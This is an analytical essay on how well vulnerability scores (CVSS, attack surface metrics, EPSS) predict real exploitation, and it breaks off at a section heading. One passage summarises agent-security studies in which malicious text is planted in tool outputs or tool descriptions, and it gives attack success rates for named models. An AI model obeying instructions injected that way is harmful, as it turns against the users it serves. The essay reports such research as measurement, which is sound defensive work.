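A flaw with no impact scores 0. For a flaw that anyone can attack easily over a network without logging in, exploitability is 20 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704, or 10.0. The base score then depends only on the impact.

| Damage | Impact | Base score |
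|---|---|---|
| Complete loss of all three | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Partial loss of all three | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Partial loss of one | 2.9 | 5.0 |

The six answers don't cover whether anyone has attacked the flaw or would want to. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a flaw published without any details gets a 10.0, so a flaw can get the highest score when analysts know almost nothing about it. The NVD also used incomplete data to approximate the scores of about 13,000 flaws published before November 2005.

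### From a rating to a patching rule

Several official rules based priorities for patching (installing fixes) on this rating. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) reports that the security standard for companies handling payment cards requires a patch for any flaw that scores 4 or more. Allodi and Massacci describe a US government procurement notice that required tools that follow a federal protocol. Under the protocol's guide, organisations should use base scores to help set priorities. Flashpoint's *CISA’s BOD 22-01 Update* notes that another US directive requires federal agencies to fix flaws with high and critical ratings.

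The payment-card threshold excludes very few flaws. Under the version 2 formula, a flaw that attackers can reach over a network without logging in scores at least 4.3 if it does any damage, unless the attack is highly complex. A company that follows the rule must therefore fix most of the flaws that outsiders could reach, and the score gives it little help in choosing among them.

### Twenty-eight patches for one exploited flaw

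Allodi and Massacci combined four data sets.

| Data set | What it lists | Number of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | Publicly catalogued flaws | 49,599 |
| Exploit-DB | Flaws with public proof-of-concept code | 8,122 |
| Exploit kits | Flaws used by attack software sold to criminals | 114 |
| Symantec | Flaws seen in real attacks | 1,277 |

Proof-of-concept code shows that a flaw can be exploited. An exploit kit is a web program that checks a visitor's computer for several known flaws and uses any it finds to install malware. The researchers compiled the exploit-kit list from more than 90 kits, partly by observing black markets.

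They divided the CVSS scores into three bands, which differ from the NVD's own. The last column follows from their counts.

| CVSS score | All catalogued flaws | Seen in attacks | Share seen in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (9 or more) | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium (6 to 8.9) | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Low (below 6) | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |
| Total | 49,599 | 1,277 | 2.6% |

Suppose a company patches every flaw with a medium or high score. It would patch 1,005 of the 1,277 exploited flaws, a sensitivity of 78.7%. It would also patch more than half of the flaws with no recorded attack, since the specificity is 44.4%. Precision is 1,005 out of 27,884, or 3.6%, compared with a base rate of 2.6%. The company would patch about 28 flaws for each exploited one, compared with about 39 if it picked flaws at random.

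The medium band causes much of this poor result. Its flaws account for three-quarters of the alarms but were exploited less often than the average flaw in the catalogue. A company that patched only the high band would need about 11 patches for each exploited flaw it fixed, and would leave 665 of the 1,277 exploited flaws (52%) unpatched.

The score has some predictive value. Its three bands give an AUROC of about 0.70, close to the 0.680 that Park and colleagues found for the logit margin before the answer. But most alarms are still false because attackers ignore 97% of the catalogue.

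Some of those alarms may have been correct, because Symantec's records come only from its own security products. They tend to miss targeted attacks on individual companies and attacks on software its customers rarely use. If Symantec had missed half of the exploited flaws, evenly across scores, the precision would rise to 7.2% and the base rate to 5.1%, which would hardly change the comparison.

Newer figures also show that few high-scoring flaws are known to have been exploited. *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*, a US government presentation, counted 56,342 flaws with high or critical scores in July 2022, and 787 flaws in the government's catalogue of those known to have been exploited. Even if all 787 had high or critical scores, they would make up only 1.4% of the 56,342.

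### An exploitability score that hardly varies

Allodi and Massacci found that the exploitability half of the formula was close to 10 for most flaws in all four data sets, and that it "resembles more a constant than a variable". It therefore does little to show which flaws are likely to be attacked.

The exploitability score cannot separate exploited flaws from the rest, even if its definition is sensible, because it is nearly the same for most flaws. About 87% of the catalogued flaws allow attacks over a network, 95% require no login, and 96% have low or medium complexity. The formula gives a flaw with all three properties an exploitability of either 10.0 or 8.6, depending on its complexity. That difference changes the base score by less than 0.7 points, whereas the damage can change it by five.

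The exception is flaws that require access to the machine itself, which score below 4 on exploitability. They make up 13% of the catalogue but only 3% of the exploited flaws, so knowing that a flaw requires such access is informative, but only for a minority of cases.

The complexity score, by contrast, is slightly misleading. The formula gives a higher score to flaws that are easier to attack, but low-complexity flaws make up 66% of the catalogue and only 57% of the exploited flaws. Flaws that combine medium complexity with high impact make up about 8% of the catalogue and 32.5% of the exploited flaws. Attackers seem willing to do more work for a larger reward, which Allodi and Massacci interpret as a return on investment. A formula that scores difficulty and damage separately does not capture this.

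### A method from research on smoking

A raw comparison can make CVSS scores look less predictive of exploitation than they are, because the catalogue contains many flaws in obscure programs that criminals have no reason to attack and that Symantec may not monitor. Allodi and Massacci therefore borrowed the case-control design that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. Those researchers started with patients who had the disease, found similar people who did not, and compared how many in each group had smoked. In Allodi and Massacci's study, exploitation takes the place of the disease and a medium or high CVSS score takes the place of smoking.

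The researchers drew random samples from each list so that the sampled flaws had a similar impact to the exploited ones. They repeated this 400 times and reported the median counts. They defined the risk reduction from patching by score as the share of medium- and high-scoring flaws that were exploited minus the share of low-scoring flaws that were.

| Flaws considered for patching | Exploited, medium or high score | Exploited, low score | Risk reduction (percentage points) |
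|---|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue | 48 of 960 (5.0%) | 4 of 289 (1.4%) | 3.5 |
| With proof-of-concept code | 104 of 878 (11.8%) | 3 of 235 (1.3%) | 10.5 |
| In exploit kits | 76 of 93 (81.7%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 61.7 |

They compare these figures with the 43% reduction in car crash deaths from seat belts, and conclude that patching by CVSS score alone gains very little. The comparison is loose because the seat belt figure is normally the share of deaths prevented, while the 3.5 is a difference between two small percentages. In relative terms, the low-scoring flaws in the first row were exploited 72% less often than the others. The table is better evidence that high-scoring flaws are rarely attacked than that the score contains no information.

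The third row also warrants some caution because it depends on only ten low-scoring flaws. The paper reports a margin of error of zero because every sample included all the available exploit-kit flaws, not because the result is certain.

Impact largely determines the CVSS score, so flaws matched on impact will mostly have similar scores. This explains some of the drop in specificity from 44.4% for the whole catalogue to 23.8% in the matched samples.

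An appendix repeats the analysis with different controls for a flaw's year and the affected software. The risk reduction ranged from −20 to +9 points for the whole catalogue, from 11 to 42 for flaws with proof-of-concept code, and from 20 to 80 for those in exploit kits. The negative values mean that low-scoring flaws were exploited more often than higher-scoring ones. Allodi and Massacci warn that one of the software controls added a lot of noise, partly because one flaw can affect several programs. Still, a score is a weak basis for a rule if its apparent benefit changes sign with the choice of controls. Their later journal article, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), develops the method further and presents it as a general way to test whether a danger score matches the risk of exploitation.

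### Demonstrations and attacks

Testing a security score requires a record of what attackers do. Public proof-of-concept code is easy to collect, and several earlier studies treated it as evidence of exploitation. Allodi and Massacci could check this assumption because they also had Symantec's records of attacks.

| Where the flaw appears | Share seen in attacks |
|---|---|
| In an exploit kit | 75.7% |
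| With proof-of-concept code, but in no exploit kit | 4.1% |
| In the catalogue only | 2.1% |

Flaws with proof-of-concept code were nearly twice as likely to have been exploited, but about 96% of the flaws in the middle row had no recorded attack. Exploit-DB also had code for only 393 of the 1,277 exploited flaws, or 31%.

Testing a severity score against the existence of proof-of-concept code can make a good score look useless. A score that picked out exactly the 1,277 exploited flaws would have a precision of 31% and a sensitivity of under 5% when tested against Exploit-DB, and a researcher would probably discard it. An earlier study by Bozorgi and colleagues had found that the exploitability subscore did not match the existence of proof-of-concept code. Allodi and Massacci point out that either the subscore or the test could have been at fault. They needed the attack data to show that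 the subscore also had little to do with real exploitation.

Security researchers and criminals tend to write exploits for different flaws. A low-complexity attack is enough to exploit 71% of the flaws in Exploit-DB and 57% of those seen in attacks. Only 18% of the flaws in Exploit-DB allow a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with 52% of those seen in attacks. Researchers often publish exploit code to earn a bounty or show their skill, and an easy flaw may be enough for that, while criminals generally want control of the machine.

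Part of the gap may exist because some programs are more worth attacking than others. In one version of the case-control samples that also controlled for year and software, about 31% of the flaws with proof-of-concept code but no exploit kit had been exploited, compared with 9% for the whole catalogue. Among comparable flaws, proof-of-concept code is therefore a better sign of danger than it appears from the 4.1% figure, though most flaws with such code still had no recorded attack.

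Jailbreak benchmarks, which also consist largely of researchers' demonstrations, may be a similarly poor yardstick for internal scores.

### Severity is not risk

The maintainers of CVSS can reply that they never designed the base score to predict attacks. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk", and the NVD's website gives the same warning. Users are supposed to add two further sets of metrics, which are defined in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). The Threat metrics cover matters such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, and the Environmental metrics cover the user's own systems.

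Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is. Allodi argues in a doctoral thesis that ranking flaws by severity alone assumes they are all equally likely to be exploited. The exploit-kit figures show that this assumption is far from true. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 0.2 for a flaw with a severity of 10 and a 2% chance of exploitation, and 3.8 for one with a severity of 5 and a 76% chance. The less severe flaw is therefore much more urgent.

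There is good evidence that the score measures severity as its maintainers intended. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked 12 experts from the group that maintains CVSS to order by severity the 66 combinations of answers that cover 90% of the NVD's flaws. The version 3.1 scores differed from the closest scale consistent with the experts' combined judgments by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This supports the score's construct validity as a measure of severity, with expert opinion as the standard. The study did not examine attacks, so it provides no evidence about outcome validity.

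Version 4.0 also rests on opinion. Its designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups in pairs. They turned the results into a ranking with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. Five members of the maintaining group then marked where "critical", "high" and "medium" should begin, and the designers averaged their choices. This is a reasonable way to build a severity scale, but a "critical" rating is not an estimate of how many such flaws attackers will use.

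Under this defence, the fault lies with the people who misuse the score, including standard-setters, as the payment-card rule shows. But the defence is incomplete. Part of the base score is named exploitability, and readers have understandably taken it as a forecast. Every user must also work out the additional answers that would bring the score closer to risk, since the NVD supplies only the base metrics. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since ordered federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to use. Its *BOD 22-01* explains that the base score does not account for actual attacks, and that attackers do not rely only on critical flaws. CVSS is still the industry standard, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which compares it with newer systems, including one trained to predict exploitation.

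### Experienced raters disagree

The CVSS formula always gives the same score for the same answers, so scores for a flaw differ when people answer its questions differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, to rate four flaws each. One question in version 3.1, called Scope, asks whether a flaw can damage anything beyond the vulnerable component. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined this answer, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. Version 4.0 dropped the question.

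Other answers were no more reliable. In one common type of flaw, an attacker stores malicious code on a web page, and the code runs when someone visits. When asked whether this attack requires the victim to do something, 58% of respondents said yes, which is correct according to the official examples. Agreement on this question was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

When 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again nine months later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but knowing the official guidance did, and more than 30% of participants had never read it. An earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues summarise found that 38% of ratings fell into a different severity class from the NVD's.

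Such disagreement limits how well any threshold can work, because analysts may disagree about whether a flaw near it is urgent. About 80% of the participants still called CVSS useful, and a shared vocabulary for describing flaws has value even when the overall scores differ. But 59% said they used CVSS to set priorities, and only 55% used either of the optional scores that adjust for threats or for their own systems.

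Internal scores for language models avoid this source of error, because two people who compute a logit gap with the same model, prompt and word lists will get the same number.

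## Vulnerability counts and attack surface

People produce a CVSS score by answering questions about a single flaw. Other software metrics cover a whole product, and some are computed directly from its code or settings, much as a logit gap comes from a model's computation. A developer might count the known flaws in a new release, count the places where outsiders can reach it, or measure the complexity of its code, and conclude from a lower number that the release is safer than the last one.

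Vulnerability counts and attack surface measurements could predict where flaws are, whether attackers can exploit them, or whether attackers do exploit them. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because a program can have many flaws that attackers can't reach, and attackers ignore many flaws they could reach.

### Adding up the ways in

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can put data in or get data out. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) scored versions of Windows by counting 20 kinds of opportunity for attack and weighting each kind. An open network socket adds 1.0 to the score. A background service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator's rights.

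Manadhata and Wing (2004), in *Measuring a System's Attack Surface*, gave the idea a formal definition and applied it to four versions of Linux. Their later version of the metric, published in 2011, keeps three separate totals. One is for entry and exit points, the functions through which data enter or leave the system. The others are for channels, such as network connections, and for stored data items, such as files. Each item contributes

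damage potential / attacker effort

A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort of using it in an attack depends on the access rights needed to call it.

An analyst scoring a hypothetical file server sets damage potential at 6 for functions with administrator rights and 2 for ordinary ones. The analyst sets effort at 1 if anyone can call the function and 2 if the caller must log in. Version 2 of the server puts the administrator functions behind a login and adds a connection for fetching security updates.

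| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Four administrator functions | 4 × 6/1 = 24 | 4 × 6/2 = 12 |
| Ten ordinary functions, behind a login | 10 × 2/2 = 10 | 10 × 2/2 = 10 |
| **Entry and exit points** | 34 | 22 |
| **Channels** (1 each) | 2 | 3 |
| **Data items** (1 each) | 5 | 5 |

Version 2 has a smaller total for entry and exit points but a larger total for channels. To rank the versions, the analyst has to decide how many functions one channel is worth. The extra channel may also make the server safer, since it delivers updates. In *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014) note more generally that security mechanisms can enlarge an operating system's attack surface while protecting the system.

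The weights are judgments about what attackers can do and would like to do. The calculation does not depend on whether any of the functions contains a flaw.

### How many known flaws do attackers use?

A vulnerability count depends on what is treated as one flaw. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) presents a program that starts with 11 flaws and adds five more, in a new software component, each time it runs. Under the rules of the official catalogue, flaws in different components get separate entries, so the count can grow without limit even though the program only repeats the same five mistakes. A cataloguer could object that five mistakes deserve only five entries, but the total would then depend on the cataloguer's judgement.

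Nayak and colleagues compared flaw counts with attacks on real computers. They combined the NVD's catalogue with Symantec's records, including nearly 300 million reports from more than six million computers over four years. They counted a flaw as exploited if Symantec had a signature for it, meaning a pattern its products use to recognise an attack.

| Product | Known flaws | Exploited | Share exploited |
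|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (XP, Vista and 7) | 860 | 132 | 15% |
| Internet Explorer 5 to 8 | 759 | 108 | 14% |
| Adobe Reader 5 to 11 | 337 | 44 | 13% |
| Microsoft Office 2000 to 2010 | 163 | 50 | 31% |

Attackers had used about 15% of the known flaws overall, and no more than 35% in any version of any product. Reader had twice as many known flaws as Office but fewer exploited ones, so ranking these two products by known flaws puts them in the wrong order. The 15% is much higher than the 2.6% that Allodi and Massacci found for the whole catalogue, probably because all four products were popular targets. Both studies rely on Symantec, so they are not independent.

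The count can also mislead when a developer compares versions of one product. The known-flaw figures below are approximate because they come from rounded ratios. The last column gives the share of computers with each version on which Symantec recorded at least one attack against that version.

| Version | Known flaws | Exploited | Computers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 7 | 65 | 11 | 17.7% |
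| Reader 8 | 180 | 29 | 18.0% |
| Reader 9 | 260 | 29 | 24.2% |
| Reader 10 | 160 | 13 | 0.02% |
| Internet Explorer 8 | 220 | 29 | 0.04% |

Adobe Reader 10 had more than twice as many known flaws as Reader 7, yet almost nobody attacked it. Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor guide to how often attacks happen. Reader 9 and Internet Explorer 8 each had 29 exploited flaws, but the share of computers attacked was about 600 times as large for Reader 9 as for Internet Explorer 8.

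Reader 10 was the first version with a sandbox, which confines a program so that malicious code can do little damage outside it. Internet Explorer 7 also introduced one, and the share of computers attacked fell from 3.5% for version 6 to 0.2% for version 7. The sandboxes probably helped, but Dumitraș cautions in *Exploited Vulnerabilities and Exercised Attack Surfaces* that products contain several defences, so the effect of any one is hard to measure. Internet Explorer 7 also dropped some old features. One Reader flaw, catalogued in 2009 before version 10 came out, drew almost 20 times as many attacks as the next most attacked application flaw. Some of the fall in attacks on Reader may reflect the absence of that flaw.

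Attackers also had less time to exploit newer versions. This probably matters little, because 90% of the exploits in Symantec's attack signatures appeared within 58 days of the flaw's disclosure.

### Measures that need attackers

Nayak and colleagues proposed replacing vulnerability counts with measures taken from computers in use. One of these, the exploitation ratio, is the share of a product's known flaws that attackers have exploited. This ratio can fall for reasons unrelated to security. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos expect the exploited share of all known flaws to keep shrinking because researchers report more flaws every year while the number exploited stays fairly constant.

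The exercised attack surface is the number of different flaws that attackers try on one computer in one month. If a computer faces 500 attacks through one flaw and one attack through another, its exercised attack surface is 2. The product's exercised attack surface is the average over all computers and months.

Survival probability is the chance that a computer has had no attack on the product by a given time after installation. Many computers leave the study early, so the researchers used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics:

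S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of computers still under observation and not yet attacked at the start of month i, and dᵢ is the number first attacked during that month. Suppose a study starts with 100 computers, 10 are attacked in the first month, and 30 others then leave the study. If six of the remaining 60 are attacked in the second month, survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Counting 16 attacks on 100 computers would give 0.84, because it treats the 30 that left as never attacked. By this method, more than 93% of Windows and Internet Explorer users could expect no attack in four years, compared with 50% of Reader users.

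A developer can't compute any of these measures on release day, because they record what attackers do afterwards. The measures also depend on the users. Computers with Reader but neither of the other two applications averaged 0.028 attacked flaws a month, while those with only Internet Explorer averaged 0.001. People who were slow to upgrade Reader also faced more attacks.

The records cover only attempts that Symantec's software blocked, whether or not the computer already had the patch, so they measure attackers' interest better than their success. In *You cannot use IDS data to talk about 0days or attacks*, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2016) criticised another study of the same data, arguing that nobody can remove the "massive observer bias". He asked what such a study would look like if the most widely used secret flaw were in Symantec's own product. The objection is strongest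 for attacks that no signature recognises. It matters less for the contrast between Reader 9 and Reader 10, unless Symantec became much worse at recognising attacks on the newer version.

### Looking for flaws in the code

Developers also try to predict which parts of a program contain undiscovered flaws. Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams tested such predictions on Windows Vista in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (2010). For each binary (a compiled program file), they measured size, complexity, editing history, test coverage, links to other binaries and how the engineers were organised. They counted a binary as vulnerable if a later security update changed it.

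The highest correlation between any measure and the number of vulnerabilities was 0.29, for how often engineers had edited the code. Zimmermann and colleagues then trained models on two-thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. With all the measures combined, the typical model found only about one in five vulnerable binaries. A different model, which used the names of the other components that each binary relies on, found 40% of them, and 60% of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable. The researchers suggest that these names reveal what a binary does, such as connecting to the internet.

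The models were better at picking out a few binaries that were likely to be vulnerable. The binary they ranked highest was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of the trials, depending on the measures used. Such a ranking would help a team with time to inspect only ten binaries, but a low score was poor evidence that a binary was safe.

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues used crashes instead. A stack trace lists the functions that were running when a program crashed. The researchers reasoned that if users' activity can crash a piece of code, attackers can probably reach it too. They collected traces from Windows 8 and checked which binaries appeared in them.

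| Source of the crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Users' applications | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| Windows kernel, the core of the system | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Both of these | 48.4% | 94.6% |
| Tests with malformed input | 0.9% | 14.9% |

(The first two shares of binaries add up to less than the combined share, so at least one of the figures must be slightly off.)

Known flaws were about 19 times as common per binary in the 48.4% of binaries as in the rest of Windows, but a team that reviewed only those binaries would still have to cover nearly half the system. Kernel crashes pointed to a far smaller share of binaries. The result may be partly circular, because testers look for flaws by making programs crash and so are more likely to find those in code that crashes. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known flaws may favour code already found to be vulnerable.

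The Windows 8 study also trained models similar to those from the Vista study. On all of Windows 8, the models found 7% of the vulnerable binaries. Limiting them to binaries that appeared in crashes raised this to 10%. In both cases, half of the binaries they flagged were vulnerable. Both studies tested predictions of where flaws are, but neither examined whether attackers used those flaws. Even if a model found every flaw in Windows, most of the flaws on its list could be irrelevant to real attacks.

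### Comparing two versions of one product

The designers of attack surface metrics did not intend them for comparing unrelated products. Howard and colleagues warn, "Do not compare apples to oranges", and give Windows and Linux as an example. Manadhata and Wing think comparing two versions of Linux is meaningful, but comparing Linux with Windows is not, because Linux and Windows offer different kinds of opportunity for attack. Li and Liu place a similar limit on the logit gap by calling it a within-model diagnostic.

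Comparing versions is reasonable because closing an entry point, with nothing else changed, removes an option for attackers without adding another. Howard and colleagues' own figures give some support. Following Microsoft's security checklists lowered the score of Windows NT 4.0 with its optional web server from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. The Code Red worm, which spread through the web server, did not affect systems secured this way.

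But the same figures are misleading when used to compare the two versions. Windows 2000 with its default settings had a lower score (342.2) than the secured NT 4.0 (395.4), yet Code Red could infect only Windows 2000. The total combined the web server with many items that were irrelevant to the worm. Howard and colleagues recommend comparing each kind of attack opportunity separately, partly because adding sockets to user accounts mixes different units.

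Attacks are also very unevenly distributed across vulnerabilities. Allodi found in *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* that fewer than 10% of exploited flaws generally accounted for more than 90% of recorded attacks. Nayak and colleagues found that users could switch off the vulnerable component for six of the ten most attacked flaws in Windows. Doing so would have prevented 67.3% of the attacks, excluding those on the flaw used by the Conficker worm. With Conficker included, the figure drops below 1%, because that flaw drew about 99% of the attacks and users couldn't switch off the component. A large reduction in attack surface can therefore leave the number of attacks almost unchanged.

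Nayak and colleagues did not compute Manadhata and Wing's metric for any product, so they did not test whether the metric predicts attacks. They wrote that nobody had validated such metrics on systems in use.

*The Agent in the Middle* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It tests whether 44 known flaws in web applications can be exploited through an AI agent that stands between the user and the application. Across three designs of the interface between agent and application, 39% to 95% of the flaws remained exploitable, depending on how much the interface exposed. Because the flaws stayed the same, this is good evidence that exposure affects whether attackers can exploit them. However, the researchers built the interfaces themselves, and the result does not show how often anyone would attack.

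Comparisons between models are less reliable. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests AI agents by placing the same malicious text either in the data a tool returns or in the tool's description.

| Attack success rate | Through returned data | Through the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

An attack surface metric with a fixed weight for each route would be badly wrong for at least one of these models. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) instead weights each interface of an AI agent by the success rate measured in repeated attacks. It calls the result stable across versions because the total cannot exceed the number of interfaces, but that limit rises whenever a new version adds an interface. The success rates also depend on which attacks the testers try, so the metric is no longer independent of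 attack tests.

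## A software score trained on observed exploitation

CVSS and attack surface metrics are based on expert judgment about what makes a flaw or system dangerous. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is instead a statistical model trained on records of attacks. It estimates, for each published flaw, the probability that sensors will detect an exploitation attempt in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes new scores every day.

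EPSS's developers fit the score to the event it is meant to predict, so it should have better outcome validity than CVSS. Their own tests strongly support this, but outside tests have had more mixed results.

### From attack records to a daily probability

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe how they built version 3 in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. Their attack records came from four organisations that run intrusion detection systems and honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attackers. Between July 2016 and December 2022, these sensors detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

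The model has 1,477 inputs for each flaw. More than 1,000 of them identify the vendor. Others cover the type of weakness, the wording of the description, the flaw's age, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code is public. The answers that determine a CVSS score are also inputs. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. This lets it learn how inputs interact, for example that public exploit code matters more for one vendor's products than for another's. Version 1 of EPSS, released in 2021, had only 16 inputs and could run in a spreadsheet.

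FIRST updates the inputs and recalculates the scores each day, so a score can jump soon after someone publishes exploit code. Recent attacks have no direct effect on the scores, because the developers use attack records only to train the model. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Some partners sell their attack data, and daily scores based on it would reveal it. Sensors also miss many attacks, so a model that relied on recent sightings would learn to treat every flaw without a recent sighting as safe. FIRST advises anyone with evidence that attackers are using a flaw to act on that evidence and ignore the score.

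The sensors record attempts whether or not they succeed, so EPSS predicts attackers' interest in a flaw. Even a flaw that attackers use may threaten few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of EPSS data, found that half of exploited flaws never showed up in more than 0.02% of organisations.

### The developers' own tests

According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, developers test the model by training it on 12 months of data ending two months ago, then comparing its predictions with the attacks recorded since. The page also compares simple patching rules, using 139,473 flaws and the attacks that sensors detected in October 2023, when attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of those flaws.

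| Rule | Flaws to patch | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| EPSS of 0.1 or more | 3,735 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule catches about three-quarters as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule and requires less than a twentieth as many patches. A lower EPSS threshold would catch more exploited flaws. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) compares the two rules on newer data at equal sensitivity. The EPSS rule flagged 6% of flaws for patching, and the CVSS rule flagged 50.7%.

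FIRST began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4. A perfect model would score 1, and guessing would score about 0.025. This description fits the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores the share of flaws that attackers tried to exploit. If so, that share was about one in 40 in the test.

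These results come from Empirical Security, which helped create EPSS, maintains it and sells related services. In September 2026, FIRST still illustrated the model's performance with the October 2023 example and gave no results for version 5.

Some of the improvement may come from newer training data rather than a better method. By May 2026, version 4 was 14 months old and predicting attacks long after its training data ended. Version 3 had shown an even larger gain over its predecessor, scoring 0.779 against 0.429. Version 4's lower score of 0.514 does not mean it was worse than version 3, because the test data were different. Version 4 also counts more kinds of evidence as exploitation, including malware activity.

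### Scoring flaws as they stood at the time

Outside researchers usually lack the sensor data, so many use the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), the US agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are confirmed to have used. *The patching rule that beats "just do the criticals"* (Heaton, 2026) counted only 1,733 entries in KEV, whereas EPSS's partners detect attempts to exploit about 12,000 flaws every month.

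Such a test must use scores from before each flaw entered the catalogue. Heaton found that 49.6% of catalogued flaws had an EPSS score of at least 0.5, apparently using current scores. Koscinski and colleagues found that only 19.9% of 1,226 catalogued flaws had reached 0.5 before they were listed. The two analyses cover different periods and versions of EPSS, but hindsight probably explains much of the gap. Exploit code and publicity often follow an attack, and a KEV listing is itself an input to EPSS. *Compute-Budgeted Exploitability Evidence Graphs for Prospective Vulnerability Triage* (2026) warns of the same problem and restricts a model to evidence available at the time of the decision.

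Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) followed this principle in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and excluded flaws already in KEV. They then selected the top 5% by each score and counted how many entered KEV in the next 180 days.

| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
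| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS (possible range) | 5 (3 to 9) | 4 (1 to 5) |
| Expected from a random 5% | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in the 2025 group, but it still missed 24 of the 40 flaws, and only one in 120 of the flaws it selected later entered KEV. FIRST reported a far higher precision of 65.2%, mainly because the two tests measured different things. FIRST scored flaws of all ages against any exploitation attempt that a sensor detected, and attackers return to old flaws repeatedly. Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested only new flaws, about which little evidence had accumulated, and checked whether they later entered KEV. Only about one in 1,000 flaws in their 2025 group did.

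Their outcome also differs from the one EPSS is trained to predict, a detected exploitation attempt within 30 days. A flaw can be attacked without being listed in KEV, and a listing date does not show when attacks began.

### Thousands of flaws with the same score

The CVSS results are ranges because so many flaws share the same score. CVSS scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible values. Version 3.1 gives a 9.8 to a typical worst case, which is a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over a network, without logging in or needing a victim's help, to seriously damage confidentiality, integrity and availability.

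In the 2025 group, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 of the list's 1,919 places to fill from the 3,743 flaws that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo had decided in advance to take the earliest published first. They therefore filled 87% of the CVSS list by publication date, which has nothing to do with danger.

They therefore also calculated the best and worst possible results from choosing among the tied flaws. Of the 40 flaws that later entered KEV, three scored above 9.8 and six scored exactly 9.8. The best choice would have caught all nine, well short of the 16 that EPSS caught. Choosing at random would have caught 5.7 on average.

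In the 2026 group, the choice among tied flaws could change which score caught more. One of the 11 flaws scored above 9.8 and four were tied at 9.8. The rule happened to select three of those four, so CVSS caught four flaws and EPSS caught three. If the tied flaws had been chosen at random, CVSS would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS. EPSS has finer scores. At most seven flaws were tied at its cutoff in either group, and none of them later entered KEV.

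The CVSS results also depend on who supplied the scores. About 60% of the flaws had a score from someone other than the NVD, such as the software's vendor. When Martinuz and Ceravolo left those scores out, CVSS caught only one of the 40 flaws and none of the 11.

### What eleven flaws can show

The 11 flaws from early 2026 are too few to show whether EPSS's accuracy changed. If it still caught 40% of such flaws, as it did in 2025, it would catch three or fewer out of 11 about 30% of the time.

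The 2026 group is also too small to show which score is better. Only flaws that one score caught and the other missed can help decide this. The 2026 group had three, two caught by CVSS and one by EPSS, which is the most even split possible. The 2025 group had 17, of which EPSS caught 14. If the scores were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes the flaws are independent, which may be wrong because attackers often exploit several flaws in one product. Martinuz and Ceravolo ran no significance tests for this reason, and they don't treat either group's results as a general verdict on the two scores.

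The results also depend on the length of the list. With the top 10% selected instead of the top 5%, EPSS caught 20 of the 40 flaws in 2025 but still only three of the 11 in 2026. CVSS caught nine in 2025 and five in 2026.

### Is 0.5 a fair threshold?

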